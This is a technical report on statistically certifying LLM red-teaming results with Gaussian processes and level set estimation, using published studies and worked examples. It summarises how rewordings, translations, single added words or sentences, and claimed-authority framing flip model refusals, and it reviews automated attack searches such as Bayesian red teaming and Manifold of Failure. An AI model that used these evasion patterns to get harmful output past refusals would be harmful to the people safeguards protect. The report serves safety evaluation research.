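| Unrelated | 589 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between every pair | 189 |
| 50 groups of 20 identical prompts | 96 |
| Correlation of 0.99 between every pair | 15 |
| All identical | 3.9 |

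A correlation of 0.8 between every pair of prompts reduces γ by only about two-thirds, because 20% of each prompt's variance is still independent of the others, and these independent parts add up across the pool.

With a squared exponential kernel, the bound on γ, (log T)^(d+1), grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. Ignoring constants, it falls below T after about 100 measurements in two dimensions and about 5 × 10¹⁷ in ten. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the bound is too loose to be useful there.

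Rougher kernels do no better. For the Matérn kernel, the results of Srinivas and colleagues imply that γ grows at most like T raised to the power d(d + 1)/(2ν + d(d + 1)), where a higher ν means a smoother function. With ν at 2.5, the power is 0.55 in two dimensions, 0.96 in ten and almost exactly 1 in a thousand. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) later improved these bounds and showed that the new ones are tight for the Matérn kernel up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could improve them only by such factors.

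Estimating the level set would be easier if the harm rate changed along only a few directions in the embedding. There is some evidence for this inside language models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied how single words affect refusals in eight models. In each model, they found one direction in the internal activations for which words that moved the model further along it tended to increase refusals more, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.77. However, this direction is in the tested model's own activations, and a tester with only a general-purpose embedding may not be able to recover it.

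A tester can also calculate γ for the actual pool instead of using general bounds. Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the input with the largest standard deviation achieves at least 63% of the maximum information gain. This takes no model calls, but the result depends on the kernel the tester chose. Doubling the length-scale makes γ smaller and the predicted saving larger, whether or not the harm rates are that smooth.

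### A prompt cleared without a test

Two prompts are enough to show what happens when the kernel is wrong. The tester's prior mean is 10% for both, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.99. The tester measures A so many times that its harm rate is known to be exactly 0%. For B, which nobody has tested, the model now predicts

mean = 10 + 0.99 × (0 − 10) = 0.1%

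standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − 0.99²) = 1.4 points

With the straddle rule's multiplier of 1.96, B's upper limit is 2.9%. This is below the 5% threshold, so LSE puts B on the safe list and will never test it, even if B's true harm rate is 90%.

A larger multiplier helps only up to a point. These are B's upper limits for the straddle rule's multiplier, the one Gotovos and colleagues used in practice, and the theorem's value for 1,000 prompts in round 100.

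| Multiplier | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 6.3 | 9.0% | 2.8% |

The theorem's multiplier leaves B unclassified at a correlation of 0.99 but clears it at 0.999. With a squared exponential kernel, making the length-scale about three times as long raises the correlation from 0.99 to 0.999. Even the most cautious multiplier therefore doesn't protect a tester who overestimates the length-scale by that much.

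At a correlation of 0.99, B's true rate of 90% is 64 standard deviations above the prediction. A draw from the specified Gaussian process would essentially never do this, so δ does not account for it. In the fixed-function version, the norm of these two harm rates is also about 64, compared with about 1 if both were 0%. A tester who entered a norm bound of 64 would get an interval containing every possible harm rate, including the true one. The function fitted to A's result alone has a norm of 1, so the tester could not tell from that result that a larger bound is needed.

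Testing B would expose the problem, but with fixed kernel settings the model's uncertainty would not increase. Suppose a third prompt, C, has a correlation of 0.99 with both A and B. If the tester measures 0% for both A and B, the model predicts 0.05% for C, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If B comes out at 90% instead, the prediction for C is 44.8%, but the standard deviation is still 1.2 points, even though two prompts that the model treats as nearly identical differ by 90 points.

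Refitting the kernel after each test could register the contradiction by shortening the length-scale or raising the noise estimate. But this works only after someone tests B, and Theorem 1 assumes a kernel fixed in advance.

### Small edits that change refusals

Real models react this strongly to small edits. Zhang and colleagues took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their models had answered and added a single harm-related word, unrelated to the prompt, to the end of each. They sampled ten responses to each version. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

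In a second experiment, they took harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they expected to have no effect changed the rate by at most 2 points. Answering harmless prompts more often isn't harmful, but the harm rate on harmful prompts depends on the same decision to refuse or answer. These figures are averages over many prompts, so the refusal rates for some prompts must have changed by more.

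Individual words have fairly predictable effects, so a better kernel may be possible. The researchers scored 71,583 words by how far each pushed one model, Qwen3.5-4B, towards refusing. On new prompts, the scores predicted how 40 words would rank by their effect on refusals, with a correlation of 0.92. But the other seven models' scores had correlations of only 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's, so a kernel that suits one model could be wrong for another.

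Longer additions can have even larger effects. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which an AI agent had already taken three harmful actions and had to choose its next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe option. With one sentence added to their instructions, they chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Changing the order of the options made little difference.

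The same sentence had almost no effect when the earlier actions were safe, with unsafe choices at 8% or less in all 17 models. Its effect depends on the rest of the text, so a kernel can't treat that effect as fixed. The sentence was in the system prompt, which a certificate holds fixed, so this experiment compares two different functions f. It still shows how much behaviour can change when most of a long text stays the same.

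Instructions about how to answer can also affect how often models refuse. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models judged whether texts were offensive, under instructions that varied in how strictly they required an answer. Models tended to refuse more when they were free not to answer, and five of them then refused between 40% and 74% of the time. On a logical inference task, the wording of the instructions made little or no difference.

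### Similar embeddings, different requests

In those experiments the wording changed while the request mostly stayed the same. Embeddings can also place two different requests very close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gives 0.98, so by this measure the opposite statement is closer to the original than the minor rewording is.

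Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested a news headline about obesity research, and most general-purpose embeddings failed to place it closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models mishandled negation in 29% of cases, although some models did much better than others.

Adjusting the length-scale can't fix this. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared exponential kernel turns a cosine similarity c into a correlation of

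exp( −(1 − c) / ℓ² )

With ℓ at 1, the negated sentence has a correlation of 0.98 with the original, and the rewording has 0.96. A tester could shorten ℓ to 0.17 to treat the negation as a different request, but this reduces the rewording's correlation to 0.25 while reducing the negation's only to 0.5. Any kernel in which correlation falls with distance has this problem, because the negation is closer to the original than the rewording is.

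Shared vocabulary causes a similar problem. "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is an ordinary programming question that shares several words with a violent one. The concern in red teaming is that a request to do something harmful and a request to prevent it may use nearly all the same words.

### Harm rates near 0 and 100%

Safety training tends to push a prompt's harm rate towards either 0% or 100%. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) describe the outputs of aligned models as bimodal, meaning that a model tends either to refuse or to comply, with little in between.

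Repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of prompts got the same label all 20 times. The prompts whose labels varied were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

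A prompt with a harm rate near 0 or 1 takes few samples to classify. Using its result to classify other prompts is harder, because even neighbouring prompts can have harm rates at opposite extremes.

The Bernoulli model, which gives each prompt a hidden score and converts it into a probability, handles extreme rates better than a Gaussian process on the rates themselves, but it doesn't remove the jumps. Suppose the kernel applies to the scores, with a prior mean equivalent to a 10% harm rate, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between prompts A and B. If A's rate is 0.1% and B's is 90%, B's score is 31 standard deviations above the value predicted after testing A. That is about half the earlier figure of 64 but still far outside any reasonable interval.

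Grading harm on a scale instead of marking it yes or no might produce some intermediate values. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people rate 1,250 prompts and their responses on a four-point scale. Of the responses, 1,109 (89%) were rated safe, 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. The scale separates mild harm from serious harm, but most responses still have the same score. The study also found that 40 responses were more harmful than their prompts, including 32 whose prompts were rated safe. A kernel based on how harmful a prompt looks would group those 32 prompts with prompts that get safe responses.

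Jumps also undermine the idea of a boundary. If f is continuous, the edge of the unsafe region consists of points where f equals h, like a contour line on a map. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* notes that when f jumps over the threshold, there may be no such points, even though the two regions are clearly separate. LSE can still sort a finite pool of prompts without a contour. But a smooth kernel models the jump as a slope and predicts middling rates for prompts whose true rates are high or low, as it did for C. Because LSE favours testing prompts with predicted rates near the threshold, it may spend many of its tests on prompts around this false slope.

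### How often paraphrases disagree

These breaks would matter little if they were very rare. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how often they occur, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five ways: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They gave five models the same texts at temperature 0, and one judge marked all the responses.

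No single kind of rewording was the most dangerous across all the models, and most of the statistically significant effects were toward safer responses. But different requests drew unsafe responses in different wordings. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response as originally written and an unsafe one in at least one other wording.

To check that this was not noise, the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models. The text of the responses often changed, but none of the 370 safety labels did. Between 82% and 94% of the rewordings kept the original intent, depending on the type, and leaving out the rest had almost no effect on the result.

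The published rates also give a rough idea of how strongly failures are correlated across wordings. If every request that failed in any wording also failed in the worst one, the share of requests failing in at least one wording would equal the share failing in the worst wording. It would be much higher if failures in different wordings were unrelated.

| Model | Worst single wording | Any of the five | If unrelated |
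|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

Four of the five models are much closer to perfect nesting than to independence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about halfway between the two. The result on one paraphrase therefore helps predict the result on another, and a Gaussian process could be used to choose the next test or estimate an average.

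GPT-4o mini responded safely to 342 of the 370 requests as originally written, but 34 of those 342 drew an unsafe response in at least one other wording. If a kernel were smooth enough to clear all five versions of a request after a safe response to the original, at least 34 unsafe prompts would end up on the safe list. A 95% certificate allows at most a 5% chance of even one such error.

Other studies find disagreements concentrated in part of the pool. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with about 65 requests that two GPT-4 models refused, and tried 25 variations of each. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But 28% of the requests got at least a partial answer to one or more variations from GPT-4o, and 32% did from GPT-4.1, while more than half never did. The kind of material requested mattered more than the style of rewording. One category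 never got through, and another got through 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1. Some variations also changed how much detail they asked for, so not all are strict paraphrases. If the pattern holds more widely, no single length-scale is right for a whole pool.

Models with the same average refusal rate can differ in smoothness. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 mostly harmless prompts in clusters of paraphrases, and compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with accepted neighbours, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The conflict score combines differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and the model's uncertainty, so it measures only indirectly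 how abruptly the refusal rate changes. The score varied widely even among prompts with embedding similarities between 0.9 and 1.

Some of the apparent jumps may come from the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge's instructions moved the measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 from 13.3% to 37.5%. A judge that reads the prompt along with the response could also mark the same response differently when the prompt is reworded. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by always showing the judge the original request. The source of a jump makes no difference to a certificate, because the judge's marks define f.

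### Does averaging smooth the harm rate?

The harm rate can jump between neighbouring prompts even though it is an average over the model's random outputs. A common reply is that only single responses jump and averages are smoother, but Zhang and colleagues measured jumps in rates over ten samples. Averaging turns a yes or no into a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't bring the numbers for two prompts closer together. If one prompt is refused every time and its neighbour is answered every time, taking more samples makes the difference more certain, not smaller.

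Raising the temperature would make the outputs more varied. In Larsen's experiment, the share of prompts with inconsistent labels across five seeds rose from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at temperature 1, so most prompts still had the same label every time. Raising the temperature also changes the system under test.

There is a more technical version of the reply. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the probabilities of its next words vary continuously with those numbers. In that space, f has no true jumps. It can still be extremely steep. Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted these numbers to make responses less harmful, and eliminated nearly all the responses that a moderation system had flagged. The adjustments were so small that every token was still closest to its original value. The harmfulness of a response can therefore change completely over less than the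 distance between one token and another. (They searched for the most effective direction, and a random nudge of the same size might do much less.)

Their method also averages the harm score over random nudges to get a smoother function. But the standard results about that function require limits on how steep the original is, and the researchers note that nobody can verify these limits just by querying the model.

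Averaging over paraphrases is more promising, because the averages for two wordings of the same request would cover mostly the same prompts. Certifying a request's average also takes no more clean tries than certifying a single prompt, provided the tester draws a new wording at random for each try.

The drawback is that the certificate then covers a request's average harm rate across wordings, not the rate for each wording. If a request has 20 wordings, and one has a harm rate of 90% while the other 19 are at zero, the average is 4.5% and the request passes a 5% threshold. In Heverin's data, only 4.4% of the variations got past GPT-4o, which is also under 5%, but 28% of the requests had at least one that did. The average is a reasonable measure for ordinary users, who don't choose their words to defeat the system, but not for an attacker, who can keep trying until one wording works.

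### Checking the kernel

A tester can check the kernel by measuring pairs of prompts that are nearly identical under it. Refuting a bad kernel this way takes fairly few requests. If about 10% of requests behave differently when reworded, as they did for GPT-4o mini, testing every wording of 30 random requests has about a 96% chance of finding at least one such request.

Confirming a good kernel takes far more measurements. Suppose the tester measures 500 prompts in a pool of 1,000 and declares the other 500 safe based on their correlations with the measured ones. If exactly one of those 500 is unsafe, a random check has to include 475 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The tester would then have measured 975 of the 1,000 prompts, and the kernel would have saved only 25 measurements.

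## Gaussian processes fitted to language model failures

A kernel too unreliable for a certificate can still help a tester find failures. In a search, a wrong prediction wastes a test or misses one failure among many, but in a certificate it can put an unsafe prompt on the safe list. Most existing systems use Gaussian processes to search for failures or estimate averages.

### Bayesian red teaming

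*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee et al., 2023) searched for inputs that make chatbots reply offensively. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as a failure. The researchers turned each input into a sentence embedding and fitted a Gaussian process to the scores, using a Matérn kernel with a separate length-scale for each embedding dimension.

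Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the maximum of an expensive function. This version tests the input with the highest expected improvement:

E[ max(v(x) − v*, 0) ]

Here v(x) is the input's score minus a penalty for sharing words and phrases with the failures already found, and v* is the highest value so far. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would search for the most offensive reply. The researchers want many failures, so they count every past score above zero as zero when they compute v*. A new input then doesn't have to produce a more offensive reply than any found so far.

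The largest pool had a million inputs written by a language model, and the limit was 20,000 queries to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. Random selection found failures in 0.8% of tests, and selection with a Gaussian process found them in 10.3%. A second version also replaced words in the inputs, using one Gaussian process to choose which input to edit and another to choose the edit. It found failures in 39.1% of tests, compared with 12% for the best competing method, even though that method had access to the chatbot's replies to the entire pool.

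This is a system for finding failures. If 0.8% of the million inputs cause failures, the pool contains about 8,000 such inputs. The version without editing found about 2,060 of them, or a quarter, and did not classify the 980,000 inputs it never tested.

### ProEval's three kinds of features

ProEval, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, is much closer to level set estimation. Huang and colleagues define the failure region as all inputs with a score of at least λ, and cite the LSE algorithm as the basis for this definition. In their experiments, wrong answers score 1 and right answers 0. They tested 16 models on nine benchmarks, using three ways of deciding which questions are similar.

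**Score features** come from other models' results on the same questions. If N older models have answered question j, with scores yᵢⱼ and an average score of ūⱼ, the question's features are the N numbers

(yᵢⱼ − ūⱼ) / √(N − 1)

The kernel is the dot product of two questions' features, which equals the covariance of their scores across the older models. The prior mean for each question is the share of older models that failed it.

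Suppose models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B, while models 3 and 4 failed only question C. The correlation is 1 between A and B and −1 between A and C. If a new model fails A, the prediction for B rises and the prediction for C falls, regardless of what the questions are about.

**Raw prompt features** are embeddings from a general-purpose OpenAI model, used with a Matérn kernel. **Tuned prompt features** are the same embeddings passed through a small network, which the researchers train on older models' scores so that the kernel fits past failures better.

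Score features can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but they rely on very strong assumptions. Because the N features of each question add up to zero, 15 older models provide at most 14 independent directions. Noise-free results on 14 suitable questions would then determine the predictions for an entire benchmark of 1,500. If every older model answered a question correctly, all its features are zero, so the new model's predicted failure rate is zero with a standard deviation of zero, and no result on any other question can change that. In red teaming, this kernel would classify as safe any prompt that all the older models had refused, even if the new model answers it.

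### How ProEval chooses and writes tests

To estimate an average score, ProEval picks the question that will most reduce the variance of the estimate. To find failures in a pool, it picks the input with the highest value of

1[ μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x) ≥ λ ] × σₜ²(x)

The first factor is 1 if the upper confidence bound reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so ProEval tests the most uncertain input among those that might be failures. ProEval multiplies the standard deviation by β, whereas LSE multiplies it by √β.

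LSE would often choose a different prompt than ProEval's rule. In the earlier comparison, LSE tested the prompt with an interval from 2% to 8% instead of the one with an interval from 4.9% to 12%. Both intervals reach above the 5% threshold, so ProEval's rule would pick the second prompt, which has the wider interval. That choice is sensible for collecting failures, but it does less to determine which prompts are safe.

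ProEval can also write new tests. It gives a language model the inputs that score highest under the rule above as examples, and tells it to find what they have in common and write a harder one. The new questions tend to copy the subject of the examples, so another version chooses a topic separately. This version favours topics that have produced failures but keeps trying the others, and asks the language model to apply the same pattern of failure to the chosen topic. One of the resulting questions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong, was whether a person could type a document on a mechanical typewriter in a dark room.

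Generated questions are useful for finding failures outside the pool. They don't fit LSE's guarantee, however, which needs a fixed pool.

### Results of the failure search

Huang and colleagues ran each method for 100 steps on Gemini 2.5 Flash. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several reasoning steps, and GSM8K of school maths problems. The table gives the share of tests that found a failure.

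| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Pool sampling, raw embeddings | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Pool sampling, tuned embeddings | 46.0% | 28.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions from likely failures, raw embeddings | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| The same, with a chosen topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Sampling from the pool with raw embeddings found failures about three to four times as often as random choice. The Gaussian process also helped with writing questions, as failure rates were only 22.3% and 6.3% when the researchers gave the language model randomly chosen examples instead. Choosing a topic didn't always help, and on StrategyQA it did worse than writing questions with no guidance.

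These failures are reasoning errors. Four of the nine benchmarks in the wider study concern safety, but in those the models rate content, and a failure means that a model disagreed with human raters. None of the experiments measures how often a model responds harmfully to a prompt.

The search also missed most of the failures. If random choice finds failures 17.3% of the time, the study's 1,603 StrategyQA questions contain about 280, and a run that finds 48 misses about 230.

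### What the averages reveal about smoothness

The experiments on average scores are a better test of the kernels, because they compare all three kinds of features. This table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after testing 1% of each benchmark (about 7 to 20 questions).

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Tuned embeddings | Other models' scores |
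|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| DIVE | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

ProEval's Gaussian process had a larger error than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks when it used raw embeddings, and a smaller error on all nine when it used other models' scores. With raw embeddings and randomly chosen questions, its error was still larger than a plain average's on eight benchmarks, so the way ProEval chose its questions can't fully explain the poor results with raw embeddings.

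This suggests that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which questions a model will fail, because questions about the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty and questions about unrelated subjects can require the same kind of reasoning. A red team could apply this by running its prompt pool through older models and grouping prompts by which models answered them harmfully. If a small change in wording made several older models answer harmfully instead of refusing, this kernel would separate the two wordings even if their embeddings were almost identical.

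The evidence against raw embeddings is weaker than it appears in the table. Across the other 15 models, raw embeddings beat random sampling in 92 of 131 comparisons, compared with 107 for score features. Each figure for active selection also comes from a single run, so chance affects the results. On GQA, the error with raw embeddings fell from 17.7 points to 1.6 when the researchers withheld all earlier results and started every question at a 50% failure rate. Having less information shouldn't help, so chance probably explains much of the difference. The paper also describes the prior mean in the main raw-embedding runs inconsistently, as coming from other models' scores in one place and as neutral in another, so it is unclear how much the embeddings themselves contributed.

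An average is only indirect evidence about individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model can come close to the right average without identifying any failures.

This seems to have happened on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues also tried rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging. All five rounded variants that used embeddings had an error of exactly 4.2 points. The most likely explanation is that they predicted no failures, which would make the error equal to the true failure rate. A safe list based on the same predictions would include nearly all of the roughly 55 questions that the model got wrong, even though an error of 4.2 points is respectable for an average.

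A kernel can also estimate the average badly and still be useful for search, because a search only needs predictions that rank the questions roughly in the right order. On StrategyQA, the estimate of the average from raw embeddings was off by 12.8 points, yet a search with raw embeddings found failures almost three times as often as random choice. This result isn't clear evidence for the kernel, since the experiment had no baseline that simply tested the questions older models failed most often.

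### Yes-or-no scores and unfamiliar models

ProEval treats each score of 0 or 1 as a true value plus normally distributed noise. Huang and colleagues chose this model because it gives exact formulas for the average, while a Bernoulli model needs approximations. They also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which is designed for yes-or-no data. Its error was far worse than that of random sampling on StrategyQA (16.5 points) and slightly better on SVAMP (5.2 points). They concluded that the approach needs more research.

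The failure search also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. That is fine for finding reasoning errors, but a prompt with a harm rate of 3% or 6% at the temperature people use would be recorded only as a pass or a fail.

A separate problem, which the researchers call negative transfer, arises when the new model doesn't resemble the older ones and past results make the estimate worse. For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, estimates of the GSM8K failure rate were off by 29.8 points with score features and by 6.3 with random sampling. In another experiment, a bad choice of older models increased the error up to a hundredfold.

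To prevent this, ProEval groups models by which questions they failed on other benchmarks and uses only the older models in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three older models, ProEval gives no estimate. This rule withheld an estimate in 17 of 78 trials and reduced the average error from 3.9 to 2.7 points.

ProEval abstains on a whole model, but a certificate would need a version of this rule that abstains on individual prompts, because a red team has to know which ones remain unresolved. A new model could fail the same questions as its group on every earlier benchmark and still respond differently to a new jailbreak. Developers often red team a model just after changing its safety training, when older models are probably the least reliable guide to its behavior.

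### What ProEval would need to certify prompts

ProEval finds failures and estimates averages, but it doesn't certify individual prompts. Its failure region contains every input whose upper confidence bound reaches the threshold, so the region is a list of possible failures. In the five-prompt example, prompt E has an interval from 3.1% to 13% and would be on that list, even though its harm rate could be below 5%. To declare a prompt unsafe, ProEval would also have to check the lower bound.

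ProEval does not classify any inputs as safe. If the inputs left off the list were treated as safe, the probability of error would be unknown, because the user sets β by hand, with no adjustment for the number of prompts or rounds. ProEval also has no stopping rule, and its searches ran for 100 steps.

The researchers also didn't check coverage, meaning how often the true scores lie inside the predicted intervals. This would take little extra work, because they already had the models' results on every benchmark question. They could stop a run after 100 tests, list the questions with upper bounds below the threshold, and count how many of those the model failed. They have released their code and data, so other researchers could try this too.

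ProEval's theorem bounds the error in the average when the tester estimates the prior from older models. It assumes far more older models than tests, and the bound is only informative if the older models also outnumber the questions. The experiments had at most 15 older models and between 700 and 2,000 questions. Huang and colleagues note that a developer could reach the required number by counting every saved version from many training runs. Even then, the theorem wouldn't limit how many unsafe prompts the model wrongly clears.

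### Manifold of Failure

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps unsafe behaviour with quality-diversity search instead of a Gaussian process. This search collects the best example of each of many kinds, rather than a single best one. The map is a 25 by 25 grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and the other for how much authority the user claims to have. A language model rates each prompt on both scales.

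The search starts with 100 prompts. In each of 15,000 rounds, it alters a prompt from the collection, sends the new prompt to the target model and has two judge models score the response for ten kinds of harm. The new prompt's score is the highest of the ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new prompt replaces the current one in the same cell if it scores higher.

| Model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Empty cells |
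|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 231 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 398 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 173 |

These maps are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't certify that a region is safe or unsafe. Each cell keeps only its worst result, and the search scores each new prompt once, at a temperature of 0.7. On Llama-3-8B, 15,000 rounds come to about 38 tries per filled cell. If every prompt in a cell had a harm rate of 3%, below a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one harmful response in 38 tries would still be 69%.

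An empty cell doesn't show that the model is safe there. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack method PAIR filled 395 cells with the same budget, so it reached at least 168 cells that the quality-diversity search had left empty. A cell's colour can also depend heavily on the cut-off. GPT-5-Mini's highest score was 0.50 and its average was 0.47, so lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45 would turn more than 40% of its filled cells from safe to unsafe.

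Repeating the search can give quite different results, and a tester can't tell from a single run how much they would vary. Munshi and colleagues ran it three times on each of five other models, with a smaller budget of 3,000 queries. The number of cells above 0.5 averaged 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77, and 95 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

The maps offer mixed evidence on smoothness. Munshi and colleagues describe failures as forming continuous regions, and for Llama-3-8B one such region covers almost the whole explored area. But they found abrupt changes at particular levels of claimed authority, and on GPT-OSS-20B a small change in a prompt's position could switch the result between safe and unsafe.

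A Gaussian process could use the two axes as its features. With only two dimensions, the information gain would grow slowly, so the predicted saving in tests would be large. But a request about fraud and a request about violence can have the same position on both axes, and the language model may refuse one and answer the other. The kernel would treat them as identical, so the Gaussian process could classify one as below the harm-rate threshold based on tests of the other.

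### Systems that certify something else

Some newer systems provide certificates, but none identifies which prompts in a pool exceed a given harm rate. The bounds from Nazeri and colleagues apply to one prompt at a time, and extending them to distributions of prompts is future work. *Lumos* (2025) certifies an average over a chosen distribution of prompts. It samples prompts independently and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to support claims such as "at least 99% of responses to this kind of prompt are safe".

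Two systems outside language models combine a Gaussian process with certification. One of them, *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), tests controllers that learn by trial and error to run safety-critical continuous processes. The paper argues that ordinary level set estimation concentrates on drawing the boundary accurately, while a developer needs to know whether the overall failure probability is low enough for deployment. DEPLOY-RL therefore chooses tests by adding a term to the straddle score that favours the conditions that most affect that decision.

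*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) separates the search for failures from the certification. It first uses a Gaussian process with a straddle score to map the starting conditions from which a system is likely to fail, choosing some tests at random in case the search gets stuck in one area. For certification, it samples more heavily from the suspected region and weights the results to correct for this. In the paper's experiments, the error in the estimated failure probability fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, compared with about 1/√n for ordinary sampling.

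A red team could use the same design. As long as every prompt had some chance of being selected, a bad kernel would make the estimate less precise without biasing it. But the certificate would cover only the pool's average harm rate.

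## Guarantees that need less smoothness

A red team that doubts its kernel can still offer a guarantee, but it has to make more calls or accept a weaker claim. It can test every prompt separately, certify groups instead of individual prompts, set a limit on how wrong the kernel may be, or look for a better measure of similarity. The call counts below are for the earlier campaign of 1,000 prompts, with a 5% harm-rate threshold and a 5% error probability.

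### Testing every prompt separately

The most cautious approach is to assume that results on one prompt give no information about any other. The task is then a thresholding bandit problem, in which each prompt is an "arm" with its own unknown harm rate and the tester wants to find every arm above the threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) compares this to an exam, where everyone above the pass mark passes, whereas the more familiar search for the best few arms is like a contest.

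How hard a prompt is to classify depends on its gap, which is its distance from the threshold plus the margin:

Δᵢ = |f(xᵢ) − h| + ε

The complexity of the whole problem is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the prompts. Here is the calculation for three prompts with a threshold of 5% and a margin of 1 point:

| Prompt | Harm rate | Gap | 1/Δ² | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 0.05 | 400 | 26% |
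| Y | 3% | 0.03 | 1,111 | 73% |
| Z | 30% | 0.26 | 15 | 1% |

A near-optimal tester would divide the tries in the same proportions, so Y would get almost three-quarters of them. The tester doesn't know the gaps in advance, but can estimate them along the way. Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm, APT, tries every prompt once and then always picks the one with the lowest value of

√nᵢ × (|observed rate − h| + ε)

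where nᵢ is the number of tries so far. Suppose X has had 1 harmful response in 100 tries, Y has had 6 in 200, and Z has had 3 in 10. In percentage points, the values are 10 × 5 = 50 for X, 14.1 × 3 = 42 for Y and 3.2 × 26 = 82 for Z, so the next try goes to Y.

The saving over equal testing can be considerable. In a pool with 900 prompts at 0.1%, 50 at 3% and 50 at 50%, the complexity is about 314,000. Testing every prompt as often as the hardest ones require would raise the total to 1,000 × 1,111, or about 3.5 times as much.

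No algorithm can do much better without sharing results between prompts. Locatelli and colleagues prove this with a set of nearly identical problems, where all the arms, or all but one, are on the same side of the threshold. Even a tester who knows every gap and only has to find the one arm on the other side needs a number of tries proportional to the complexity. A red team looking for one unsafe prompt in a safe pool faces much the same problem.

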